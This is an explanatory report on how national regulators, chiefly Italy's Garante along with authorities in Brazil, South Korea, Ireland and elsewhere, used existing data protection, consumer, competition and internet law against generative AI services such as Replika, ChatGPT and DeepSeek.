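# How Regulators Outside the Major AI Powers Applied Existing Law to Generative AI

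## The authorities, their laws and their powers

From 2023 on, public authorities in Italy, Brazil, South Korea, India, Turkey and several other countries placed limits on chatbots and image generators. They relied on existing rules on personal data, consumer protection, competition and online content, which legislatures had not written with AI in mind.

In early 2023 none of the countries covered here had a general AI statute in force, and most had no large AI company of their own. Yet Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered limits on the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and on ChatGPT at the end of March. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), an economic study of the Italian ban, lists China, Russia and North Korea as states that shut out ChatGPT earlier. The Italian orders were different because the regulator gave written reasons under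 a general law and the company could challenge them in court.

Regulators could act on generative AI largely because older laws cover more than their subjects suggest. A chatbot takes in personal data, is marketed to consumers, often depends on another company's platform and produces text for the public. Authorities with staff and legal powers already oversaw each of these activities. *Generative AI and data protection* calls data protection authorities "already AI regulators", and Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) describes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, as the Union's first effective enforcement framework for AI, well ahead of its AI Act.

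This report covers countries other than the United States and China. China has written separate rules for generative AI services, as the Network Law Review notes. American agencies apply older law, such as consumer protection, as the regulators in this report do. But an official in Rome, Brasília or Seoul is usually dealing with a foreign firm, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Meta AI, Grok and Replika are American and the company behind DeepSeek is Chinese.

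Italy belongs on the list even though its data law is European. The GDPR has the same text in every member state, but national authorities enforce it, and in early 2023 the Garante acted alone and for Italian territory only. (A company with a main office in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's authority, under a rule called the one-stop-shop. OpenAI had no EU office at the time.)

### Generative AI, training and use

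Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or sound on request, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Grok. The company that offers such a service is its provider. Providers handle data both in training, when they build or improve a model from large amounts of data, and in use, when the finished model responds to a request.

Use affects the person typing, while training can affect anyone whose words or personal details ended up in the data, including people who have never opened the app. The Garante therefore demanded rights for non-users as well as users when it set its conditions for ChatGPT's return (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023).

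The remedies for use and training also differ. A provider can stop use in one country within hours by blocking visitors from there, but it cannot undo training that way, because the data has already shaped the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds this mismatch in the Italian case, where the order applied to the ChatGPT service although part of the complaint concerned past training. Other products that ran on OpenAI's models, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available in Italy throughout. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, but an app maker that rents its model from another company may be unable to correct what the model learned.

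Regulators had dealt with the use of personal data in AI training before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) required a chatbot company to pseudonymise its training data, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023). Pseudonymising data means removing or replacing details that identify a particular person.

### Four kinds of authority

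**Data protection authorities** enforce the law on personal data, which covers any information about a living person whom someone could identify from it. They can ask what entitles a chatbot's provider to use people's data and whether the provider has told those people. The Garante, the PIPC, Brazil's ANPD and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) appear repeatedly in this report. They have broad powers. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* lists the Garante's, which include warnings, orders to comply, temporary or permanent restrictions on processing, and orders to correct or delete data. "Processing" legally means doing almost anything with data, from collecting it to erasing it.

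Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis before it processes personal data, and three come up often with chatbots. Consent means that the person agreed. Contract means that the company needs the data to deliver what the person signed up for. Legitimate interest needs no agreement, but the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned.

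In April 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to stop using contract as its legal ground for training on users' data and to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. If OpenAI chose legitimate interest, it had to let users object. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information on health, sexual orientation or religion. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* summarises a November 2026 case in which the Belgian authority found that a chatbot app could train on ordinary conversations under legitimate interest but needed explicit consent for sensitive ones.

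**Consumer authorities** ask whether a company misleads its customers or hides something they need to know. With chatbots, the obvious concern is hallucination, a false or invented statement that the system presents as fact, and whether the provider warns about it clearly enough. The authorities also consider design. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a paper on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026), the risks listed in the CMA paper included "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

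**Competition authorities** are mainly concerned with whether a powerful company is using its position to keep rivals out, rather than with what a chatbot writes. Italy's competition authority (AGCM, which also enforces consumer law) and Brazil's (CADE) took up this question when Meta changed its terms for other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

**Media and communications authorities**, along with ministries and courts in some countries, consider whether content is lawful and whether the service carrying it has met its legal duties. Much depends on safe harbour, a platform's immunity from liability for what its users post. A platform can lose this immunity if it fails in certain duties, typically the duty to remove unlawful material once it has notice, and then be liable for the post as if it were the publisher. Safe harbour is hard to apply to chatbots because no user wrote the chatbot's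 answer.

Rules for platforms have had a similar difficulty. According to *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), published in spring 2026 by the Brussels think tank CFG, the EU's platform law covered AI harms on social networks but missed standalone chatbots. That gap narrowed on 31 August, when ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services under closer scrutiny (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

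These bodies of law apply at the same time, so one product can have several regulators. Regulators also take on work outside their original remit. Brazil's ANPD began as a data protection authority, but by August 2026 it was preparing to check whether platforms and AI tools, including ChatGPT, complied with the Marco Civil, the country's general internet law, as Panho (2026) reported in *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*.

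### How a case runs

Most cases pass through a trigger, a request for information, an urgent order, negotiation, a final decision and an appeal, though not always in this sequence. The Garante's short order on Replika, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), shows several of these stages.

The Garante took up Replika after journalists tested the app and reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante then checked for itself and found that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but never verified their age. CADE's case began with a complaint from two Brazilian chatbot services, Luzia and Zapia, the month after WhatsApp announced its new terms.

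A request for information normally comes next. The Garante instead attached its request to the urgent order against Luka, Replika's American developer, so the restriction took effect before the company had replied. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and justify itself, and faced a separate fine if it did not answer.

An urgent order is a binding measure that an authority takes before its investigation ends. Under the GDPR, it is a temporary limitation on processing. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so limiting the processing of the data of everyone in Italy amounts to banning the service there. The European Audiovisual Observatory recorded that OpenAI responded to the order against it by blocking Italian users. If the Garante's board cannot meet in time, its president may sign an order alone, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting,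 which must take place within thirty days.

Competition authorities have a comparable tool, usually called an interim or preventive measure, which they justify by the harm that might occur while they investigate. The European Commission, which took over part of the WhatsApp dispute, imposed interim measures on the grounds that Meta's conduct broke the rules "at first sight" and threatened serious and irreparable harm to competition (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

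The two sides then negotiate, and the order gives the company a reason to hurry. The outcome may be a list of conditions with deadlines, as with ChatGPT in April 2023. Consumer and competition cases may instead end in commitments, where the company offers changes, the authority makes them binding, and the case closes without a finding that anyone broke the law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) uses the word more loosely, announcing "clear commitments" that several companies made in discussions not to train AI on private messages. The DPC says it will take further regulatory action where necessary.

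Ireland does much of its work outside the sequence. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters there, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), describes voluntary talks in which officials try to influence a product before it launches. Sometimes a request is enough, as when X paused AI training on data gathered by its agent Grok Bot after the DPC asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

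A final decision, if one comes, can take years. According to the Garante's *AI*, the authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, more than two years after the urgent order, and simultaneously opened a new inquiry into how the company had trained its model. Appeals can come at any stage and can succeed or fail. Luka had 60 days to contest the 2023 order, rather than the 30 given to Italian companies, because it is based abroad. In Brazil, a federal court suspended CADE's WhatsApp measure in the month CADE issued it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*, but CADE's own tribunal upheld the measure in March 2026.

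### Companies with no office in the country

The GDPR applies even to a company with no EU presence if it offers a service to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, takes the same approach. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes the LGPD as heavily inspired by the GDPR.

The law may require a foreign company to name a local representative whom officials and users can contact. OpenAI had one in Europe in March 2023, although it had no office there. A representative may do little to help users. In September 2026 the PIPC followed up on companies that had done badly in its review of privacy policies. Callers to OpenAI's Korean representative were given an email address, but nobody answered the emails. DeepSeek answered Korean users in Chinese. The PIPC recommended improvements to both companies, NewsTomato reported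 in *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

If a company ignores a binding order, the authority can fine it. The Garante (2023) warned OpenAI of a penalty of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and breaching a Garante order is also a crime in Italy. Kim (2026) reports in *A ‘10% hacking fine’ that benefits only the government* that South Korea is moving to raise the maximum fine from 3 to 10 percent of total revenue for companies that leak personal data.

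Daily penalties put steadier pressure on a company because they add up until it complies. Belgium set a penalty of €2,000 a day for the chatbot app if it missed a four-month deadline. In April 2026 CADE upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day against WhatsApp and Facebook's Brazilian subsidiary after finding that a new charge on chatbot messages defeated the purpose of its order.

Fines are easier to collect from companies with a local presence. Meta has subsidiaries with assets and staff in Brazil and Italy, but a firm with nothing in the country can leave a fine unpaid unless a court in its home country helps to enforce it. The authority's remaining option is to restrict access, by having network operators block the site or by asking Apple and Google to remove the app from their national stores. The company then loses its local users, who can no longer use the service. In a small market the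 threat may be weak, since a provider can decide that leaving is cheaper than complying.

### Timeline, February 2023 to December 2026

Many of the European entries up to March 2026 follow the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

| Date | Country | Service | Law used | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy | Replika | GDPR | Urgent order |
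| March 2023 | Italy | ChatGPT | GDPR | Urgent order |
| June 2024 | Ireland | Meta's AI models | GDPR | Training paused |
| Mid-2024 | Brazil | Meta AI | LGPD | Training suspended |
| August 2024 | Ireland | Grok | GDPR | Urgent court application |
| November 2024 | Italy | ChatGPT | GDPR | €15 million fine (annulled March 2026) |
| January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek | GDPR | Urgent order |
| February 2025 | South Korea | DeepSeek | Personal Information Protection Act | New downloads suspended |
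| April 2025 | Italy | Replika | GDPR | €5 million fine |
| June 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek | Consumer law | Investigation opened |
| July 2025 | Turkey | Grok | Internet law | Blocking order |
| December 2025 | Italy | Chatbots on WhatsApp | Competition law | Interim measure |
| January 2026 | Brazil | Chatbots on WhatsApp | Competition law | Interim measure |
| January 2026 | India | Grok | Information technology law | Notice to X |
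| June 2026 | EU (European Commission) | Chatbots on WhatsApp | Competition law | Interim measure |
| August 2026 | Brazil | ChatGPT and others | Marco Civil | Checks announced |
| September 2026 | South Korea | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and others | Personal Information Protection Act | Recommendations |
| November 2026 | Belgium | Chatbot-building app | GDPR | Order to comply |
| November 2026 | Ireland | Grok Bot | GDPR | Training paused |
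| December 2026 | Ireland | AI agents | GDPR | Promises on training |

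## Emergency orders under data protection law: Italy

The Garante has used two of its GDPR powers against chatbots. Article 58(2)(f) lets it impose a temporary or definitive limitation on data processing, and Article 58(2)(d) lets it order a company to comply and specify how and by when. With Replika and ChatGPT, it used a limitation to halt each service, then a compliance order to set the conditions for its return.

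The power to limit data processing under Article 58(2)(f) does not depend on a finished investigation, and the article does not mention urgency. Urgency matters because an internal rule lets the Garante's president sign orders alone in urgent cases. President Pasquale Stanzione used this rule to sign the Replika and ChatGPT orders in 2023. All four board members adopted the DeepSeek order in 2025.

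The Garante also had to show that it had jurisdiction. None of the three companies had a recognised EU establishment at the time, so it relied on Article 55 of the GDPR, which gives each authority power to act on its own territory, and Article 3(2), which extends the regulation to foreign companies serving people in the EU. DeepSeek and Luka, the developer of Replika, contested the Garante's jurisdiction on different grounds.

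### Replika

Replika creates a "virtual friend" that the user can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Luka marketed it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. The two main app stores rated it for people over 17, while Luka's own terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other minors. The app did not enforce these limits, and the Garante found that it carried on even after users said they were minors. The Garante also noted app store reviews in which users complained of sexual content. It reasoned that an app meant to affect people's moods posed a greater risk to emotionally fragile people.

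The Garante was concerned about Replika's unsuitable replies to children, and it applied data protection law by examining the chatbot's privacy policy. The policy gave none of the essential information about the use of children's data and so breached Article 13, the duty to inform. Without that information the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on, though it could rule out contract for children, because minors in Italy lack the legal capacity to conclude a contract of this kind. The order of 2 February 2023 therefore cited Article 6 (legal basis) as well as Articles 5 (general principles), 8 (children's consent online), 9 (sensitive data) and 25 (data protection by design). Since Luka had no means of telling children from adults, the limitation covered everyone in Italy.

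Luka blocked Italian users on both the app and the website. On 31 March and again on 26 April, it asked the Garante to lift the order. It attended a hearing on 31 May, and in June it offered to end sexual conversations in Italy and charge for romantic ones, with the payment also serving as an age check. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order, subject to six conditions. Luka had to show an updated privacy policy before registration, put an age gate on every registration page, and make it easy for people to exercise their data rights. It also had to add a "cooling-off period" to stop a child whom the gate had just refused from entering another date of birth. Finally, it had to produce a plan for keeping out minors and another for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka wrote on 14 July that it had met all six conditions.

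The Garante issued its full decision on 10 April 2025 and fined Luka €5 million. It judged the service as it stood on the day of the urgent order (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). Luka had not filed a defence or asked for a hearing after receiving the formal charges in February 2024.

The Garante found that Luka's old privacy policy mentioned contract, consent and other legal authorisation without linking any of them to a particular use of data, and gave no legal basis for using data to develop the model. Luka later produced an impact assessment that relied on legitimate interest, but the document was undated and did not weigh the company's interest against people's rights. The privacy notice was available only in English. It did not make clear that the service was for adults only, gave no period for keeping data, and suggested that Luka sent data to the United States, which Luka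 denied.

The Garante based its finding on age checks on Luka's own claim that Replika was only for adults. If so, any data it collected from children was more than the service needed, which breached the principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), along with the duties in Articles 24 and 25 to build safeguards into a service. The Garante also dropped its charges about children's consent under Article 8, because a company that does not offer its service to minors has no duty to find a legal basis for processing their data. Article 8 was one of six articles that the emergency order had cited as breached. The Garante had already left another, Article 9, out of the formal charges.

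The decision also casts doubt on Luka's letter of July 2023. When the Garante's technicians tested the age checks, they found that a user could bypass the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and entering another email address. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the true one and keep the account. The Garante gave Luka thirty days to fix these faults and the remaining gaps in its privacy policy. In its new inquiry into training, the Garante asked what kinds of data Luka had used to build the model and whether the company had anonymised them.

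Luka appears to have appealed. The Garante said in notes on the decision and its press release that it will not apply the additional penalty of publishing the fine order while court proceedings against the decision are pending.

### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI then confirmed that users might also have seen the names, email addresses, and last four card digits and card expiry dates of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The Garante opened an inquiry based on press reports and on 30 March issued order no. 112, which covered much more than the breach. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, lists four concerns. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it had collected (Article 13), it had no legal basis for training on that data (Article 6), ChatGPT produced false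 information about people (the accuracy principle in Article 5), and the service had no age check although it was meant for people over 13 (Articles 8 and 25).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to propose a meeting, and its managers met the board by video on 5 April. The company then sent two letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to revoke the order. The board ratified the order on 8 April. On 11 April it issued order no. 114, in which it kept the limitation in place but agreed to suspend it if OpenAI met the first seven of nine conditions by 30 April.

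The conditions below come from the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and OpenAI's responses from its letters to the authority.

| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data and what rights they have | Published a privacy policy on training, with help pages |
| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | Added a form for objections and deletion requests, beside a dedicated email address |
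| 3. Let people correct false personal data, or have it deleted if correction is technically impossible | Said it was still researching correction; took requests by email or through the same form |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they first return | Linked the policy on the home, login and registration pages; showed existing users a window with the links |
| 5. Stop relying on contract for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
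| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object easily | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by their declared age | Refused people who gave an age under 13; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Sent a list of options on 31 May; chose an outside firm, Yoti, on 29 September |
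| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers and put up a web page, without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on the first seven points on 28 April and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) and The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). The shutdown had lasted four weeks.

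OpenAI could still train on people's chats after it changed its legal basis from contract to legitimate interest, but users gained a right to refuse, which the GDPR does not provide when the basis is contract. Correcting personal data was harder because a language model has no file on each person that staff can amend, and OpenAI could offer little more than a channel for requests. The Garante had asked for a filter that kept out minors, but OpenAI let in teenagers who said that a parent had agreed, and it relied on their word.

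The Garante nevertheless welcomed the measures on 28 April and pressed the company for proper age verification and the information campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. By then the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, had set up a task force on ChatGPT.

OpenAI ran into problems with both outstanding conditions after the service resumed. For the campaign, it gave *La Repubblica* an interview with Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and proposed making a video with the Garante. On 18 May the authority objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. The Garante replied in June that the plans fell below its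 expectations and refused to let the company use its logo. It had reserved the right to take urgent action again, but it responded with letters and eventually counted the campaign among the breaches behind its €15 million fine, which the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled.

Age verification took until the end of September. OpenAI had suggested several methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and had pointed out that European authorities had no common position. The Garante left the choice to the company. OpenAI chose Yoti, which was to check people's identity documents or estimate their age from a selfie, without passing any data to OpenAI. OpenAI put the average error of the selfie method at 1.79 years. An error of that size would matter little for an eight-year-old but would make it hard to tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

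### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app topped the download charts in late January 2025, and within days the consumer group Altroconsumo complained about it to the Garante. On 28 January the authority wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the service, in Hangzhou and Beijing. According to the Garante's *IA* (2025), it asked which personal data they collected and from where, on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and what they used for training. It gave them 20 days to reply.

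The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Stanzione told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not". In a reply dated the same day, the companies behind the app wrote that they had removed it from the stores themselves, that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. They did not answer the Garante's main questions.

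On 30 January the board ordered an immediate limitation. It had checked that day and found that the website still worked from Italy. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in. The Garante considered this proof beyond doubt that the companies offered their service to people in Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites more articles than either of the 2023 orders, and several of them concern the companies' refusal to engage. The Garante found that the companies had breached Article 31, the duty to cooperate with an authority, by failing to answer properly, and Article 27 by not naming an EU representative. The privacy policy was in English only and did not tie each use of data to a legal basis, contrary to Articles 6, 12, 13 and 14, so people could not properly exercise their rights under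 Chapter III. The Garante treated storage in China as a failure of security under Article 32 and did not cite the GDPR's separate rules on sending data abroad.

DeepSeek's argument about jurisdiction was weak on the facts, though not absurd. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, which the Garante quoted in the Replika case, a company must show an intention to offer its service to people in the EU. A website that opens everywhere proves little about intention, but an app that tops the Italian download list and that the company then withdraws specifically from Italian stores is better evidence. The Garante had drawn a similar inference about Luka, treating how quickly the company blocked Italy as proof that it had been serving Italy.

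The order has had little effect on the web service. Some weeks after the order, Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reported that the website remained open and that people who had installed the app could still use it. The latest official description comes from Italy's consumer authority, AGCM, which ran a separate case against DeepSeek. In a decision it took after mid-November 2025, more than nine months after the Garante's order, AGCM described the website as accessible from Italy and the app as voluntarily withdrawn from the Italian stores.

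### Why OpenAI complied and DeepSeek did not

A limitation order binds only the company that receives it. In 2023 OpenAI and Luka complied by blocking visitors from Italy themselves. DeepSeek declined to do the same for its website, and the Garante could not block the site itself. It wrote to Aiip, an association of internet providers, to point out the breach, but according to Longo it could not demand a block because no Italian law gives it that power. The providers took no action, and Italy's biggest operators, including Tim and Fastweb, do not belong to the association. Italian law does require providers to block pirated football streams and illegal betting sites. The Garante was considering whether to seek help from Agcom, the communications regulator, or to ask parliament for a similar power over data protection breaches.

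So the result depended on what each company stood to lose. OpenAI had launched its paid subscription on 1 February 2023. It told the Rome court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order, although the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment only in February 2024. A company settling in Europe had good reason to avoid starting with a fight against one of its regulators while the others watched. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, the company had no office outside China, and it denied any interest in the Italian market. Longo makes the same distinction between American technology firms, which have offices and large revenues in Europe and tend to comply in the end, and foreign companies that have neither.

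The Replika case suggests that a company's commercial interest in a market matters more to compliance than whether it has an office in Europe. Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead, but it never named the company there or produced a document, and the Garante did not believe it. Luka still promptly blocked access from Italy and spent more than four months negotiating its return, because it wanted Italian customers and the order kept it from serving them.

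Three companies are a small sample from which to draw a rule, and DeepSeek did not ignore the Garante entirely. Its app left the Italian stores one day after the Garante requested information and one day before it issued the order. If the Garante caused the withdrawal, it did so through the information request. The binding order produced no visible change in the service.

The two companies also differed in what they could gain by talking to the Garante. OpenAI had lost the whole Italian market, and order no. 114 listed the conditions for getting it back. DeepSeek's website kept serving Italian users while the company disputed the Garante's authority, so DeepSeek would have gained nothing from such a list.

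### Acting first and hearing the company later

The ChatGPT order drew a procedural objection within days. Carlo Blengino, in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023) on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, pointed out that the president alone had signed the order and that it did not explain its "extraordinary urgency". One official had made a widely used service unavailable to a whole country before its provider could respond. Another member of the list, Antonio (2023), replied that the breach of 20 March was probably the reason for the haste. The breach explains why the Garante opened a case, but it is a weaker reason for a ban, since a leak caused by a bug differs from the concerns about training data, accuracy and users' ages, which had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier.

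Emergency orders can be defended as provisional. The president's measure needed the board's confirmation, as Il Foglio (2023) stressed at the time, and this safeguard worked reasonably well in the ChatGPT case. The board heard OpenAI on 5 April, before ratifying the order on 8 April, so the company could respond within a week, although the order had already harmed it. OpenAI also had the resources to wait. For Luka, a much smaller business built around one app, a limitation that began in February and was still in force in mid-June was a heavier burden, and its provisional status was less reassuring. The Garante's later decision dropped two of the articles it had first cited, which shows the risk of acting on a quick reading of the facts, but it upheld the central finding that Replika had no age checks and children could use it.

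The word "provisional" fits the DeepSeek order less well. Its text imposes a "definitive" limitation and declares the processing unlawful, yet it also describes the investigation as incomplete and leaves room for further measures. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, an analysis for the law firm Bird & Bird, reads the limitation as lasting until the companies have resolved the problems the investigation raised. But the full board adopted this order, and DeepSeek had replied, though briefly, when given the chance.

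Companies can also go to court, but this is slow for a service that loses users every day it is offline. When OpenAI later challenged its fine, the Rome judge suspended payment on 21 March 2025, 37 days after scheduling the hearing. ChatGPT had returned to Italy in 29 days through negotiation. A company may reasonably prefer to accept the regulator's conditions even if it thinks the order is unlawful, in which case the courts do not review the order.

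The Garante can no longer use the power against OpenAI as freely as it did in 2023, because the company now has a lead authority in Ireland. It keeps a narrower emergency power under Article 66 of the GDPR. A national authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may bypass the lead authority and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Tribunale di Roma listed this among the exceptions to the lead authority's role in the judgment that annulled the fine.

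## The Italian fine on OpenAI and the question of who may decide

After ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, the Garante spent another eighteen months investigating its launch. On 2 November 2024 it adopted decision no. 755, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering the company to run a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case. The court did not rule on the alleged breaches, so no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT.

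### What the Garante found

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, received a written defence in March and held a hearing in April. It judged the service as it stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order, and found five breaches. It named a date on which it considered each breach complete.

| Breach | GDPR articles | Complete on | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notify the Garante of the data leak of 20 March 2023 | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
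| Did not identify a legal basis for training before starting | 5(2), 6 | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, jointly with the next two |
| Did not tell users and non-users about training | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 30 November 2022 | (joint) |
| Had no means of checking users' ages | 24, 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | (joint) |
| Did not run the 2023 information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

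OpenAI contested all five. It had reported the leak to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, and assumed that the Irish authority would tell the others. But its Irish subsidiary did not exist until the next day. The Garante held that a company with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every country whose residents the leak affects. The leak affected 440 people in Italy. The Garante considered the breach minor and set the fine accordingly.

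On the legal basis, OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the provider's intention to offer a service is what counts, and that a free, easy website open to the whole world showed that intention from the first day, 30 November 2022. By then OpenAI should have chosen its legal basis and been able to prove it. The documents it produced were an impact assessment, first drafted on 24 February 2023, and an undated analysis of its legitimate interest.

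The Garante treated the lack of information about training as the most serious of the three linked breaches. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and articles it had published since 2016. The Garante thought an average user was very unlikely to look these up, and people who had never used ChatGPT had even less reason to. OpenAI also said that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age checks. The Garante relied instead on OpenAI's own terms, which required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission but gave the company no way to know whether a parent had agreed.

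The total fine was about 1.58 percent of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and added that training might have affected anyone in the country with information about them online. Christakis, a legal scholar who reviewed the case for the Cross-Border Data Forum, questioned the amount because Clearview AI had been fined only €20 million for mass biometric surveillance, but he thought the findings were hard to contest.

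The new campaign was meant to make up for the failed one in 2023. OpenAI had to explain on radio and television, in newspapers and online how it used the data of users and non-users for training, and how people could object or ask for deletion. The Garante had to approve the content first. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it appealed. The appeal automatically suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million.

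The Garante had also charged OpenAI with a sixth breach, of the principle that personal data must be accurate, because ChatGPT invented facts about people. It made no finding on this charge. OpenAI was still working on the problem, so the Garante classed the breach as continuing and sent that part of the file to Ireland. It also left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training at all.

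### How the one-stop-shop works

Article 55 of the GDPR limits each national authority to its own territory, so a company with no EU establishment answers separately to every authority whose residents it affects. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT.

Article 56 overrides that rule for cross-border processing by a company with a main or only establishment in the EU. The authority in that establishment's country becomes the lead authority. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. Those authorities can still handle a purely local case, take urgent provisional measures, or act when the lead authority decides not to handle a matter.

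To gain a lead authority, a company must prove that it has a real and lasting establishment in the EU. Registering a subsidiary is not enough. On 13 February 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) added that a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and can put those decisions into effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*.

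OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023 and opened a Dublin office that September. It then emailed users that the subsidiary would take charge of their data in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland from 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the change as an apparent effort to reduce friction with regulators. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally told OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

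The Garante had opened its formal proceedings twenty days earlier, on 26 January, when it undoubtedly had the power to do so, but it issued its decision more than eight months after the recognition. The GDPR has no rule for a case in which the company gains a lead authority while proceedings are under way.

The EDPB had addressed this problem at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Its *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) concluded that the lead role can change hands until an authority reaches a final decision. If a company from outside Europe creates an establishment there while a case is pending, the case goes to the authority of the country where the establishment is. Steps the first authority has already taken remain valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence. The EDPB wanted a clear, fixed cutoff so that two authorities would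 not both claim the lead and no case would be left without a lead authority.

### Finished breaches and continuing breaches

The Garante accepted the Opinion but argued that it covered only some breaches. The regulator relied on paragraph 16, where the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one consists of several similar acts over a period.

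The Garante concluded from this that a case moves to the lead authority only if the breach is still going on when the company sets up the establishment. It therefore kept jurisdiction over breaches that OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. In court, the Garante added that the rules in force when a breach occurs should govern it, and that no one-stop-shop had applied to OpenAI when the breaches occurred.

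The argument makes some sense. Ireland had no connection with what OpenAI did in late 2022, while the Garante had opened the case, collected the evidence and heard the company. But the Garante overstated the EDPB's Opinion, writing that its principles applied *esclusivamente*, "exclusively", to continuing and continuous infringements, when the EDPB had written "mainly".

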